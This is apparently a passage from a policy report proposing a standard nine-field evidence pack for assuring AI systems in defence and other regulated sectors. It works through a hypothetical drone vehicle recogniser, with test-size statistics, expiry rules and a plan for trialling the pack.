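The target is the existing industry standard of detecting 90% of serious defects with 95% confidence. By the zero-failure formula, testing 29 defective welds with no misses would be enough to show this. But a model could meet the target and still clear two of every 20 seriously defective welds. If the radiographer checked a random 5% of the cleared images, they would have only about a 10% chance of seeing either of those two. The developers' test images also include no sound welds, so the tests can't measure the model's false alarm rate.

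ONR concluded that goal-setting regulation accommodates AI better than rules-based systems, whose laws and standards need time to mature. It found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. ONR was judging its own framework, using mock assurance cases and limited information, and it says its conclusions aren't a formal regulatory position.

Goal-setting is difficult to apply to AI now. When ONR judges whether a company has met a goal, it often relies on established good practice to fill in what the law leaves out. ONR says good practice for AI in nuclear plants is still emerging.

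*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), by the safety consultancy Adelard, examines the consequences for ONR. A nuclear company normally justifies a computer-based system by showing that the developers followed accepted standards or good practice, and by having somebody independent assess the finished system. For AI, good development practice is hard to define, and any definition may soon be out of date. The independent assessors can often do little more than test the trained model from outside, and Adelard considers it very unlikely that such tests alone could provide enough confidence.

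Adelard therefore recommends assessing the whole system around the model, including its monitors and operators. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) adds that published principles such as "transparency" need to be broken down into claims, each with the evidence that would support it. So ONR's own advisers want a more definite list of what to supply, even within a goal-setting regime.

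### Six possible reasons for the missing format

ONR says openly that uses of AI vary so much that, in the near term, each will probably have to define its own evidence. The required accuracy differs widely across its examples. The weld model has to find 90% of serious defects, a model that measures the runniness of waste sludge has to be right about two drops in three, and a waste-sorting system has to match a manual process that makes no errors. But ONR examined all of them under the same three claims: that the requirements are adequate, that the system meets them at first, and that it will continue to meet them. FDA's form also covers very different devices by changing its questions. Rules could therefore set common headings for evidence even where uses are too varied for a single pass mark.

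One reason to set no format is to leave responsibility for safety with the organisation being regulated. Cullen insisted that managing safety must remain the operator's job, and ONR says a nuclear company stays legally accountable even when a contractor does the work. For JSP 936, this reason is an inference from the risk owner's role. A rule can require a form without shifting responsibility, since a medical company is still responsible for its device after completing FDA's form. An official pass mark would be riskier, because a team that reached it might stop looking for problems.

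Official sources most often give immature methods as the reason for not setting a format. Adelard says AI standards are not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessment, and the UK's Military Aviation Authority and NIST have made similar points. Immaturity probably explains more than any other reason, although EASA listed its objectives for machine learning while many of the methods were still unsettled. If immaturity is the main cause, formats should appear as methods improve, and this has started in UK defence. CSIS reports that the Defence AI Centre's model card template is now in use across the Ministry of Defence, and recommends that the centre also publish the minimum evidence for each of JSP 936's five risk levels.

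**Secrecy and intellectual property.** The Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London studied the market for AI assurance through 15 interviews with officials and companies. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) reports that assurance companies often can't see the training data or learn how the armed forces will use a system. CSIS adds that the ministry's standard contract terms on intellectual property were designed around patents and technical documents, and don't cover training data or a model's parameters. Both sources describe obstacles to producing evidence. That these obstacles also explain the missing format is a weak inference, because the FDA keeps submissions confidential but lets anyone download the blank form. Secrecy probably does more harm by hiding completed examples that other teams could learn from.

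**Speed.** In April 2026, the Ministry of Defence opened a three-month route for buying software and AI. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award, according to CSIS. Officials may fear that a detailed form would slow purchases or soon become obsolete, as the long wait for offshore regulations might suggest, but this too is an inference. Once a form exists, it should save time, because a team without one might spend the first month of a three-month purchase agreeing what evidence to supply.

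Karner and colleagues found that senior decision-makers and procurement staff may not know what evidence they can ask suppliers for, and CSIS describes a shortage of AI expertise among buyers. Neither gives this as the reason many rules set no format, but it could be one, because writing a good form takes experts. The shortage is also a strong argument for having a form, because a few experts could write one form for hundreds of less experienced risk owners.

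### Why aviation and medicine could fix a form

Three features seem to have helped aviation and medicine, though this explanation comes from comparing the regimes and not from the regulators themselves.

FDA can set a format partly because it is a single gatekeeper. Every company that wants to sell a new medical device in the United States has to deal with FDA, so it can design one form and its reviewers can learn to read it. UK defence, by contrast, has many risk owners, and the US military services make many of their own decisions.

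Airliner software is also a narrower class of products than the AI that JSP 936 covers. It varies a lot, but engineers can rank all of it by the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. JSP 936 covers both a truck recogniser and a language model in a personnel department, whose worst failures have little in common. This is a reason to write several forms instead of one. The ministry could begin with image recognisers, which it already compares on identical tests in its AI Model Arena.

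The last is the power to refuse entry. EASA and FDA can keep a product off the market, and neither needs the product for its own use. A risk owner can also refuse to sign, but often belongs to an organisation that wants the equipment and may be short of time. The Pentagon's independent test office can criticise a weapon but does not decide whether to field it.

The lack of a single, disinterested gatekeeper is therefore a bigger problem for defence than a lack of power. As the customer, the ministry can refuse to pay for any system that arrives without the evidence it asked for. According to CSIS, some defence contracts already require Cyber Essentials, a standard security certificate. The ministry could make an evidence form compulsory in the same way, but someone would have to judge whether the evidence was good enough, whereas checking for a certificate only involves confirming that the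 supplier has one.

### The best case for each side

A fixed form lets a buyer compare two suppliers' results and see, for example, which one never tested in fog. CSIS says this is hard now because each model card describes its system in its own terms. A form also lets an auditor find the same information in every file, and lets a second unit reuse the first unit's evidence. In the offshore industry, which lacked such reuse, one company complained to HSE's researchers that it had to write separate safety cases for installations of identical design.

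Suppliers have their own reasons to want more detail. Interviewees told Karner and colleagues that JSP 936 had been useful for "anchoring and orientating" discussions, but high-level guidance left assurance companies unsure which criteria to assess a system against. A small company can't easily price a test programme if the customer might ask for 30 trials or 3,000. These interviews can't show how common the problem is, and companies that sell assurance benefit from rules that require more of it.

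The best argument for open duties is that the people closest to a system can look for dangers that a form's writers didn't foresee. A form written for image recognisers a few years ago would probably have had no field for the notes that an AI agent keeps between tasks. A team using that form for an agent could have filled in every field and still missed one of the main reasons the agent's behaviour changes. Open duties also let a team spend most of its effort on the largest risk. One industry interviewee warned Karner and colleagues that common criteria for every type of AI could miss some risks and overburden fairly harmless systems.

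The claim that open duties prevent box-ticking is less convincing. The Nimrod's safety case became a paper exercise even though it had no rigid form, and Karner and colleagues found that some people in defence and security already see AI assurance as "box-ticking". Under either kind of rule, people are more likely to think about the danger if they expect a capable reader to question their answers.

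Most of this disagreement is about how much a form should prescribe. Comparison and audit require common headings, while those who argue for fit mainly object to common methods and pass marks. Karner and colleagues suggest simplified worksheets that list the evidence a supplier must provide. One official they interviewed wanted the government to set the criteria and thresholds, suppliers and outside assurers to test against them, and the government to check the result. Such a worksheet could still let a team leave a field empty if the team gave a reason that the risk owner accepted. Aircraft software developers already do something similar when they list their departures from the plan in the final summary for the regulator.

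## A standard evidence pack, field by field

A common form for AI evidence would have to suit a vehicle recogniser, a chest X-ray reader and a driverless taxi without requiring the same tests for all three. One way to do this is to have every team complete a fixed core of nine fields, with annexes for particular sectors and levels of risk. Most of the fields already appear in published formats, but the combination and the rules for rejecting an inadequate entry are new. Nobody has tried the whole pack on a real system.

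### One claim at the top

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at the US Department of Defense's AI office, is the closest existing starting point for a standard evidence pack. It begins with a single claim for every system, that within its defined scope and throughout its life, the system will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks".

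The work then has three phases. First, the team divides the main claim into smaller ones, decides what evidence each needs, and agrees how reviewers will judge the result. Second, it tests the system, fixes problems and retests until the reviewers accept the case. Third, it monitors the system in service and reassesses it when necessary. An assurance plan covers all three phases, so the supplier and the reviewers know before the first test what the evidence has to show.

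Kapusta and colleagues want one argument to cover safety, security, performance and law because separate reviews can miss a danger that none of them covers. A security team might look for familiar weaknesses in a robot's software while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. If neither considers whether a misleading image could make the robot move dangerously, both could approve the robot.

The framework sets no pass marks, test methods or roles, and leaves templates to future work. The nine fields are one way to fill that gap.

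### The nine fields

| Field | What goes in | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended use and ODD | Users, task, prohibited uses and a list of every condition in the ODD | Buyer, with the people who will use the system |
| 2. Claims | Each claim with its limit, the reason for that limit, and links to evidence for and against | Project team, before testing |
| 3. Data record | Origin, dates, labels, gaps, and how the team kept training and test data apart | Supplier |
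| 4. Test design and results | Plan, independent unit, and trials, misses and uncertainty for each condition | Test team separate from the developers |
| 5. Failures and defeaters | Known errors, open doubts, and reasons for closing the others | Test team and an outside reviewer |
| 6. Human use | How well people work with the system and whether they catch its mistakes | Human factors specialists, with typical users |
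| 7. Security | Attacks tried, their results, and who could alter the data or the model | Security team, with access from the supplier |
| 8. Change history | Versions of the model, data and hardware, and the evidence each change affects | Supplier, then the unit that operates the system |
| 9. Sign-off | Decision, conditions, remaining risk and expiry date | Risk owner, by name |

A list of headings alone would let a supplier fill every field with something useless. Each field therefore needs a rule for rejecting an entry, and a decision that the entry is meant to inform:

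| Field | An entry is inadequate if | Decision it informs | Closest existing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended use and ODD | It says "all weather", or omits a condition that users expect | Where may people use the system? | JSP 936; CETaS system card |
| 2. Claims | The limit has no reason, or no result could have counted against the claim | What must the tests show? | Kapusta and colleagues; AMLAS |
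| 3. Data record | Neighbouring video frames could be in both the training and test data | Does the test score mean anything? | Pentagon data cards; AMLAS |
| 4. Test design and results | It gives only an average, or counts 300 frames of one vehicle as 300 trials | Is the system good enough in each condition? | Pentagon test manual |
| 5. Failures and defeaters | It lists only doubts that the team has already resolved | Should the team restrict the system or do more work? | Defeater cards |
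| 6. Human use | The operators knew when to expect a mistake | How much can depend on the operator? | FDA draft guidance |
| 7. Security | It covers the network but not deceptive inputs | Can the system face a deliberate opponent? | CETaS system card |
| 8. Change history | It gives version numbers but not what changed | Which tests must the team repeat? | FDA change control plans |
| 9. Sign-off | Nobody in particular accepts the remaining risk | May people rely on the system, and until when? | CETaS system card |

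The last column gives the source of each subject. The rejection rules and the link from every field to a decision are mostly new, although some of the rules come from faults in earlier systems. Another new requirement is that the fourth field have a row for every condition in the first, including untested conditions.

### Why the fields can't be optional

When developers choose what to include in public reports on general-purpose models, they often leave out basic information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test. For a typical benchmark, only 10.7% of the documentation fields were filled in, and the field for a plan registered in advance was empty for every benchmark.

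Developers left out more than outsiders did. Where both had reported results for the same model and benchmark, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings, while developers had filled in none. This may partly reflect how Reuel and colleagues collected the data, since a setting in a developer's technical report might not have reached the databases they used.

Information about the testers is also scarce. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from AI developers and outside testers. Only three gave any details of how the testers were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and only seven described the access and resources the testers had. None gave criteria for when its results would be out of date. Of 21 government and industry governance frameworks, only eight covered the integrity of the evaluation process and two covered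 the testers' access. The test field in the evidence pack should therefore name the testers and state who paid them and what they couldn't inspect.

Small omissions can change how readers interpret a result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting checklist for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies it to reports from three leading companies. One report gave OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a virology test in which the model picked one answer. When the test's designers used a harder version with several correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who didn't know which version the report used could have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1.

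None of the three reports specified what result would have changed the company's conclusion, so the claims field requires a limit before testing starts.

Other projects have drawn up similar lists. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format for recording who ran a test, on which model, and with which settings and metrics. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) provides a questionnaire about how an evaluation works. Either could supply detailed headings for the test field when the system is a language model.

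However, a complete report can describe a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues say their checklist is for assessing the reporting, not the evaluation itself. Reuel and colleagues also avoid grades and pass marks, which suits a public database. A risk owner has to make a decision, so the evidence pack needs the rejection rules as well.

### Annexes for sector and risk

Some systems would need less evidence than the nine fields require, and others would need more. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a testing framework for UK government departments, contrasts an assistant that corrects typing errors with a system that diagnoses illness. The assistant's team might complete the core in two pages, with one sentence in the security field explaining why nobody attempted an attack. The diagnostic system would need the full core and at least two annexes.

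| Annex | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Defence | Legal review, classified results, and tests against camouflage and deception |
| Civil aviation | Learning-assurance records and results on the aircraft's own computer |
| Medical devices | Results for each patient group and clinical site |
| Road vehicles | Scenario tests, crash reports and miles driven |
| AI agents | Tools, permissions, saved notes, and variation between repeated runs |
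| High risk | Full assurance case, a repeat of the main test by an independent team, and a case against approval |

Boban calls the government framework "not a checklist or a rigid standard", and departments can adapt it. The evidence pack would be stricter. A team could leave out an annex or shorten an entry, but it would have to keep all nine headings, and the risk owner would have to accept the team's reason for any empty field.

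### A shortened pack for a vehicle recogniser

Suppose an army wants a drone that finds vehicles in four kinds of weather over three kinds of terrain, which makes 12 conditions. The risk owner wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is no more than 2% in each condition. The zero-failure formula gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) = 148.3, so the team needs 149 independent trials per condition, all without a miss, or 1,788 in total. At 40 trials a day, the testing would take about 45 flying days.

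The invented pack, much shortened, might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use and ODD | Reports vehicles to an operator; not for choosing targets. Daylight, 100 to 300 metres up, in clear weather, rain, fog or snow, over farmland, woodland or towns |
| Claims | Misses fewer than 2% of vehicles in each condition, because patrols can plan for one unseen vehicle in 50 |
| Data record | 24,000 training pictures from six sites, of which 310 show snow; all test pictures come from three other sites |
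| Test design and results | 149 passes planned in each condition, with no misses allowed; no vehicle appears twice at the same site |
| Failures and defeaters | Missed three vehicles under branches in fog. Open doubt: no test vehicle had a camouflage net |
| Human use | 17 of 20 operators noticed a bus that the recogniser had marked as a military truck (95% confidence interval 64% to 95%) |
| Security | A patterned sheet on the roof hid the vehicle in 4 of 30 attempts |
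| Change history | Version 2.1, retrained in October 2026; no results carried over from version 2.0 |
| Sign-off | Approved for ten conditions until 31 January 2028, with the risk owner's name and signature |

The test field would also contain the results for each condition:

| Condition | Passes | Misses | Highest plausible miss rate, at 95% confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of ten conditions | 149 | 0 | Just under 2% | Supports the claim |
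| Fog over woodland | 149 | 3 | 5.1% | Doesn't support the claim |
| Snow over towns | 0 | None recorded | No limit | Untested |

The supplier could truthfully report three misses in 1,639 passes, a rate of 0.18%. Even allowing for uncertainty, the overall rate would be below 0.5%, far better than the army asked for. But a patrol in foggy woodland might face a miss rate of 5%.

### Three misses and an untested condition

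The plan could have allowed some misses from the start. For three, the required number of passes n is the smallest that satisfies

P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3) ≤ 0.05

where P(k) is the probability of exactly k misses in n passes if the true miss rate is 2%. The answer is 386. The last column below gives the chance that a recogniser with a miss rate of only 0.1% passes in all 12 conditions:

| Misses allowed in each condition | Passes in each condition | Passes in total | Chance that a very good recogniser passes |
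|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 1,788 | 17% |
| 1 | 236 | 2,832 | 75% |
| 2 | 313 | 3,756 | 95% |
| 3 | 386 | 4,632 | 99% |

A plan that allows one miss may be the best compromise here. It needs about 60% more flying than the zero-miss plan, but the very good recogniser passes it more than four times as often.

If the team responded to three misses in foggy woodland by flying another 237 passes and applying the 386-pass rule to the total, the recogniser would have two chances to pass. If the team extended the test after any miss, a recogniser with a true miss rate of 2% would pass about 8.4% of the time, above the 5% that the risk owner agreed to. A fresh series of 386 passes would avoid this, provided that the pack also keeps the first series. If the team retrains the recogniser instead, it has to test the new version in the other conditions as well.

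For snow over towns, the pack also needs to record why nobody tested it, what the army will do instead, who accepted the gap, and what would close it. The entry might record that no snow fell at the town site during the trials, patrols will search by eye in those conditions, the risk owner agreed to this on a given date, and the team will carry out a planned series of test flights next winter. "Not applicable" would be wrong because snow over towns is part of the intended use.

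The supplier might argue that the recogniser works over towns in clear weather and over farmland in snow, so it should also work over snowy towns. The pack can include this argument but must label it as an inference and list the obvious defeater, that snow on a parked car may look much like snow on a low roof.

Boban's framework has three possible recommendations after testing: proceed, proceed with conditions, or do more work. Here, proceeding with conditions is reasonable as long as the drone or its operator can recognise the two excluded conditions.

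### Records that software can check

Machine-readable records would let software check that every result belongs to the version on sale, which someone would have to do by hand if the team supplied the pack as an ordinary document. Each claim would have a number, and each result would include the number of the claim it supports or weakens. The records would also contain a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the delivered model's hash differed from the one in the test record, the software would flag the mismatch.

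*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAL, a NIST format for cybersecurity records, to AI. It adds 16 properties, including the measure, its limit, the reason for the limit, the related risk and what should happen after a failure. For the drone, the limit would be 2% and the reason would be that the patrols need to plan.

The format was tried on a credit-scoring model and a system that labels organs in body scans. One of the credit model's five checks measured how equally the training data treated age groups. The score was 0.286 against a minimum of 0.50, so the software automatically opened a repair task. The published example also gives two figures for the equivalent comparison between men and women, 0.818 and 0.787. The minimum was 0.80, so the first figure passes and the second fails. Structured records make such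 a conflict easier to find, but someone still has to work out which figure is right. Rodrigo Cilla Ugarte founded the company that develops the software, so a trial by an independent team would be useful.

The pack could also reuse formats for the assurance argument. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM) is a standard for machine-readable assurance cases. According to the University of York, it unifies several notations, including GSN and CAE. The standards body OMG requires conforming tools to import and export a common file format, so a supplier and a buyer could use different software. CycloneDX, a format for lists of software components, has fields for claims, evidence, counter-evidence and signatures.

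None of these formats can guarantee that an entry is true. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424*, the formal version of CycloneDX, defines no way to enforce accuracy or completeness. Software can reject a pack that has no row for a condition such as snow over towns, but only if somebody listed that condition in the ODD.

### Where to keep the evidence

Evidence is often hard to find even in companies that build safety-critical products. *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 12 people at six European car and medical companies about evidence that their products could resist attack. Participants from three of the companies said their organisation, or their part of it, had no specific structure for storing such evidence. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical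 Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) concludes that companies mostly leave this work to individual teams, and that the main difficulties are organisational.

Two of the six companies kept the evidence in a central tool, and four left it in each team's own systems. A central store makes it easier to reuse evidence and control access, but it is hard to maintain in a large company. One interviewee also warned that a complete collection would be "attractive material for attackers". With separate stores, teams don't have to move anything, but an assessor may need access to several systems to check one claim.

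Participants from three companies favoured a tool that links to the evidence and leaves the files where they are. This would suit the pack. The risk owner would receive a short document, with each entry linked to a fixed version of the full record. The links have to last. One interviewee pointed out that a vehicle may be in use for 15 to 20 years, by which time the supplier may have replaced its storage system or gone out of business. The buyer should therefore keep its own copy of the most important records.

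Mohamad and colleagues also found that responsibility for evidence was spread across many roles. Developers usually created it, product owners or risk owners often owned it, and security officers collected it. For each field, the pack should name one person who must answer questions about it. The six companies came from the researchers' own contacts and the interviews were about cybersecurity, so AI test teams may have somewhat different problems.

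The risk owner may not have time to follow every link. Reuel and colleagues offer the same records as both a plain-language summary and a more detailed research view. The pack could similarly include a one-page summary of the supported claims, the excluded conditions and the most serious open doubt.

### Classified results and suppliers' secrets

The army can't tell every reader which patterned sheet hides a vehicle from its drone. It could put the details in a classified annex and use a marker in the core to state that the annex exists, which claim it affects, whether it supports or weakens that claim, and who may read it. Without the marker, a reader might assume that nobody had tried such an attack. If the marker would reveal too much, the whole security field has to be classified, and the risk owner needs clearance to read it.

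Commercial secrets need a different solution. The supplier may refuse to hand over its training pictures because a competitor could use them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that an independent body examine any detail too sensitive to publish and provide a statement for the report. For the drone, an outside laboratory could inspect the pictures and confirm that none came from the test sites. Its statement should describe what it checked and what it couldn't see.

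The supplier shouldn't be able to hide test results in this way. A miss rate in fog reveals little about how the recogniser works, and the buyer can't make a decision without it.

### Expiry dates and retesting

Every approval should end on a fixed date, even if nothing seems to have changed. Vehicles, camouflage and operators' habits can all change without anyone altering the software. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when someone identifies a possible new risk. The pack can turn this into a list that the team agrees before approval:

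| Trigger | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| Retrained model | Repeat the trials in every approved condition |
| New camera or onboard computer | Replay stored pictures, then repeat some flights in each condition |
| Use in a new region or season | Treat it as a new condition until the team has tested it |
| New type of vehicle or camouflage | Test it separately, and suspend the claim for that type |
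| Monitoring detects a serious mistake or unfamiliar pictures | Investigate, and restrict use if the cause is unclear |
| Expiry date | Review every field, and repeat any test that no longer matches how people use the drone |

Under these rules, a supplier that retrains its model would have to repeat the 1,490 passes in the ten approved conditions, which would take about 37 flying days. A supplier that improves its model every month couldn't keep up. It could test on a large set of stored pictures and fly fewer passes, but it would first have to show that results from stored pictures predict results in the air. Otherwise the army should accept fewer updates.

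### How to test the pack itself

Researchers should trial the pack before any ministry makes it compulsory. They could start by checking whether different assessors reach the same verdict. Reed and colleagues offer a useful procedure. For most tests, two analysts scored the report separately and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then discussed the disagreements, and the companies could object before the scores became final. Researchers trialling the pack should also publish how often the assessors agreed before the discussion.

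The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two assessors each accept 70% of entries and agree on 80% of them. By chance they would agree on 58% (0.7² + 0.3²), so kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which is only moderate agreement. Reuel and colleagues reported values from 0.865 to 0.895 when two people sorted published recommendations into categories, but judging whether evidence is adequate is probably harder. If kappa is low for one field, its rejection rule may need clearer wording.

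Assessors can agree and all be wrong, so the trial also needs planted faults, as suggested for defeater cards. One group would get the pack and the other would get ordinary reports of the same evidence. One fault might be test pictures from a site used in the model's training data, and another might be a result from the previous version of the system. Researchers should also count false alarms, since an assessor who objects to everything would find every fault.

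Such a trial would need more people than it might seem. If assessors found 50% of the faults in ordinary reports and 65% with the pack, researchers would need about 170 independent judgements in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 17 assessors judging ten faults each. But one person's judgements aren't independent, because careful assessors tend to find more faults than careless ones. If the correlation between one person's judgements were a modest 0.1, each group would need about 32 assessors.

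The trial should also record the hours that suppliers, testers and assessors spend. Staufer and colleagues warn that thorough reporting takes time that auditors may not have, especially in small organisations. The first pack will probably take longer than an ordinary report. Any time saving is more likely when a second unit buys the same drone, so researchers should record the hours spent on that purchase too.

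Performance in service is the hardest measure. For each approved condition, people could label a random sample of the drone's pictures and compare the miss rate with the one claimed. If the drone missed 6% of vehicles in rain when the pack had supported a limit of 2%, researchers would need to find out whether the tests were unrepresentative, the conditions had changed, or the result was one of the occasional errors that 95% confidence allows.

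Rejected systems normally never enter service, so nobody would learn whether the assessors were right to reject them. Where safe, an army could run a rejected recogniser without showing its reports to operators, and compare its misses with those of an approved one. If the two perform equally well, or assessors with the pack find no more faults than those without it, the ministry should shorten or redesign the pack before asking every supplier to complete it.
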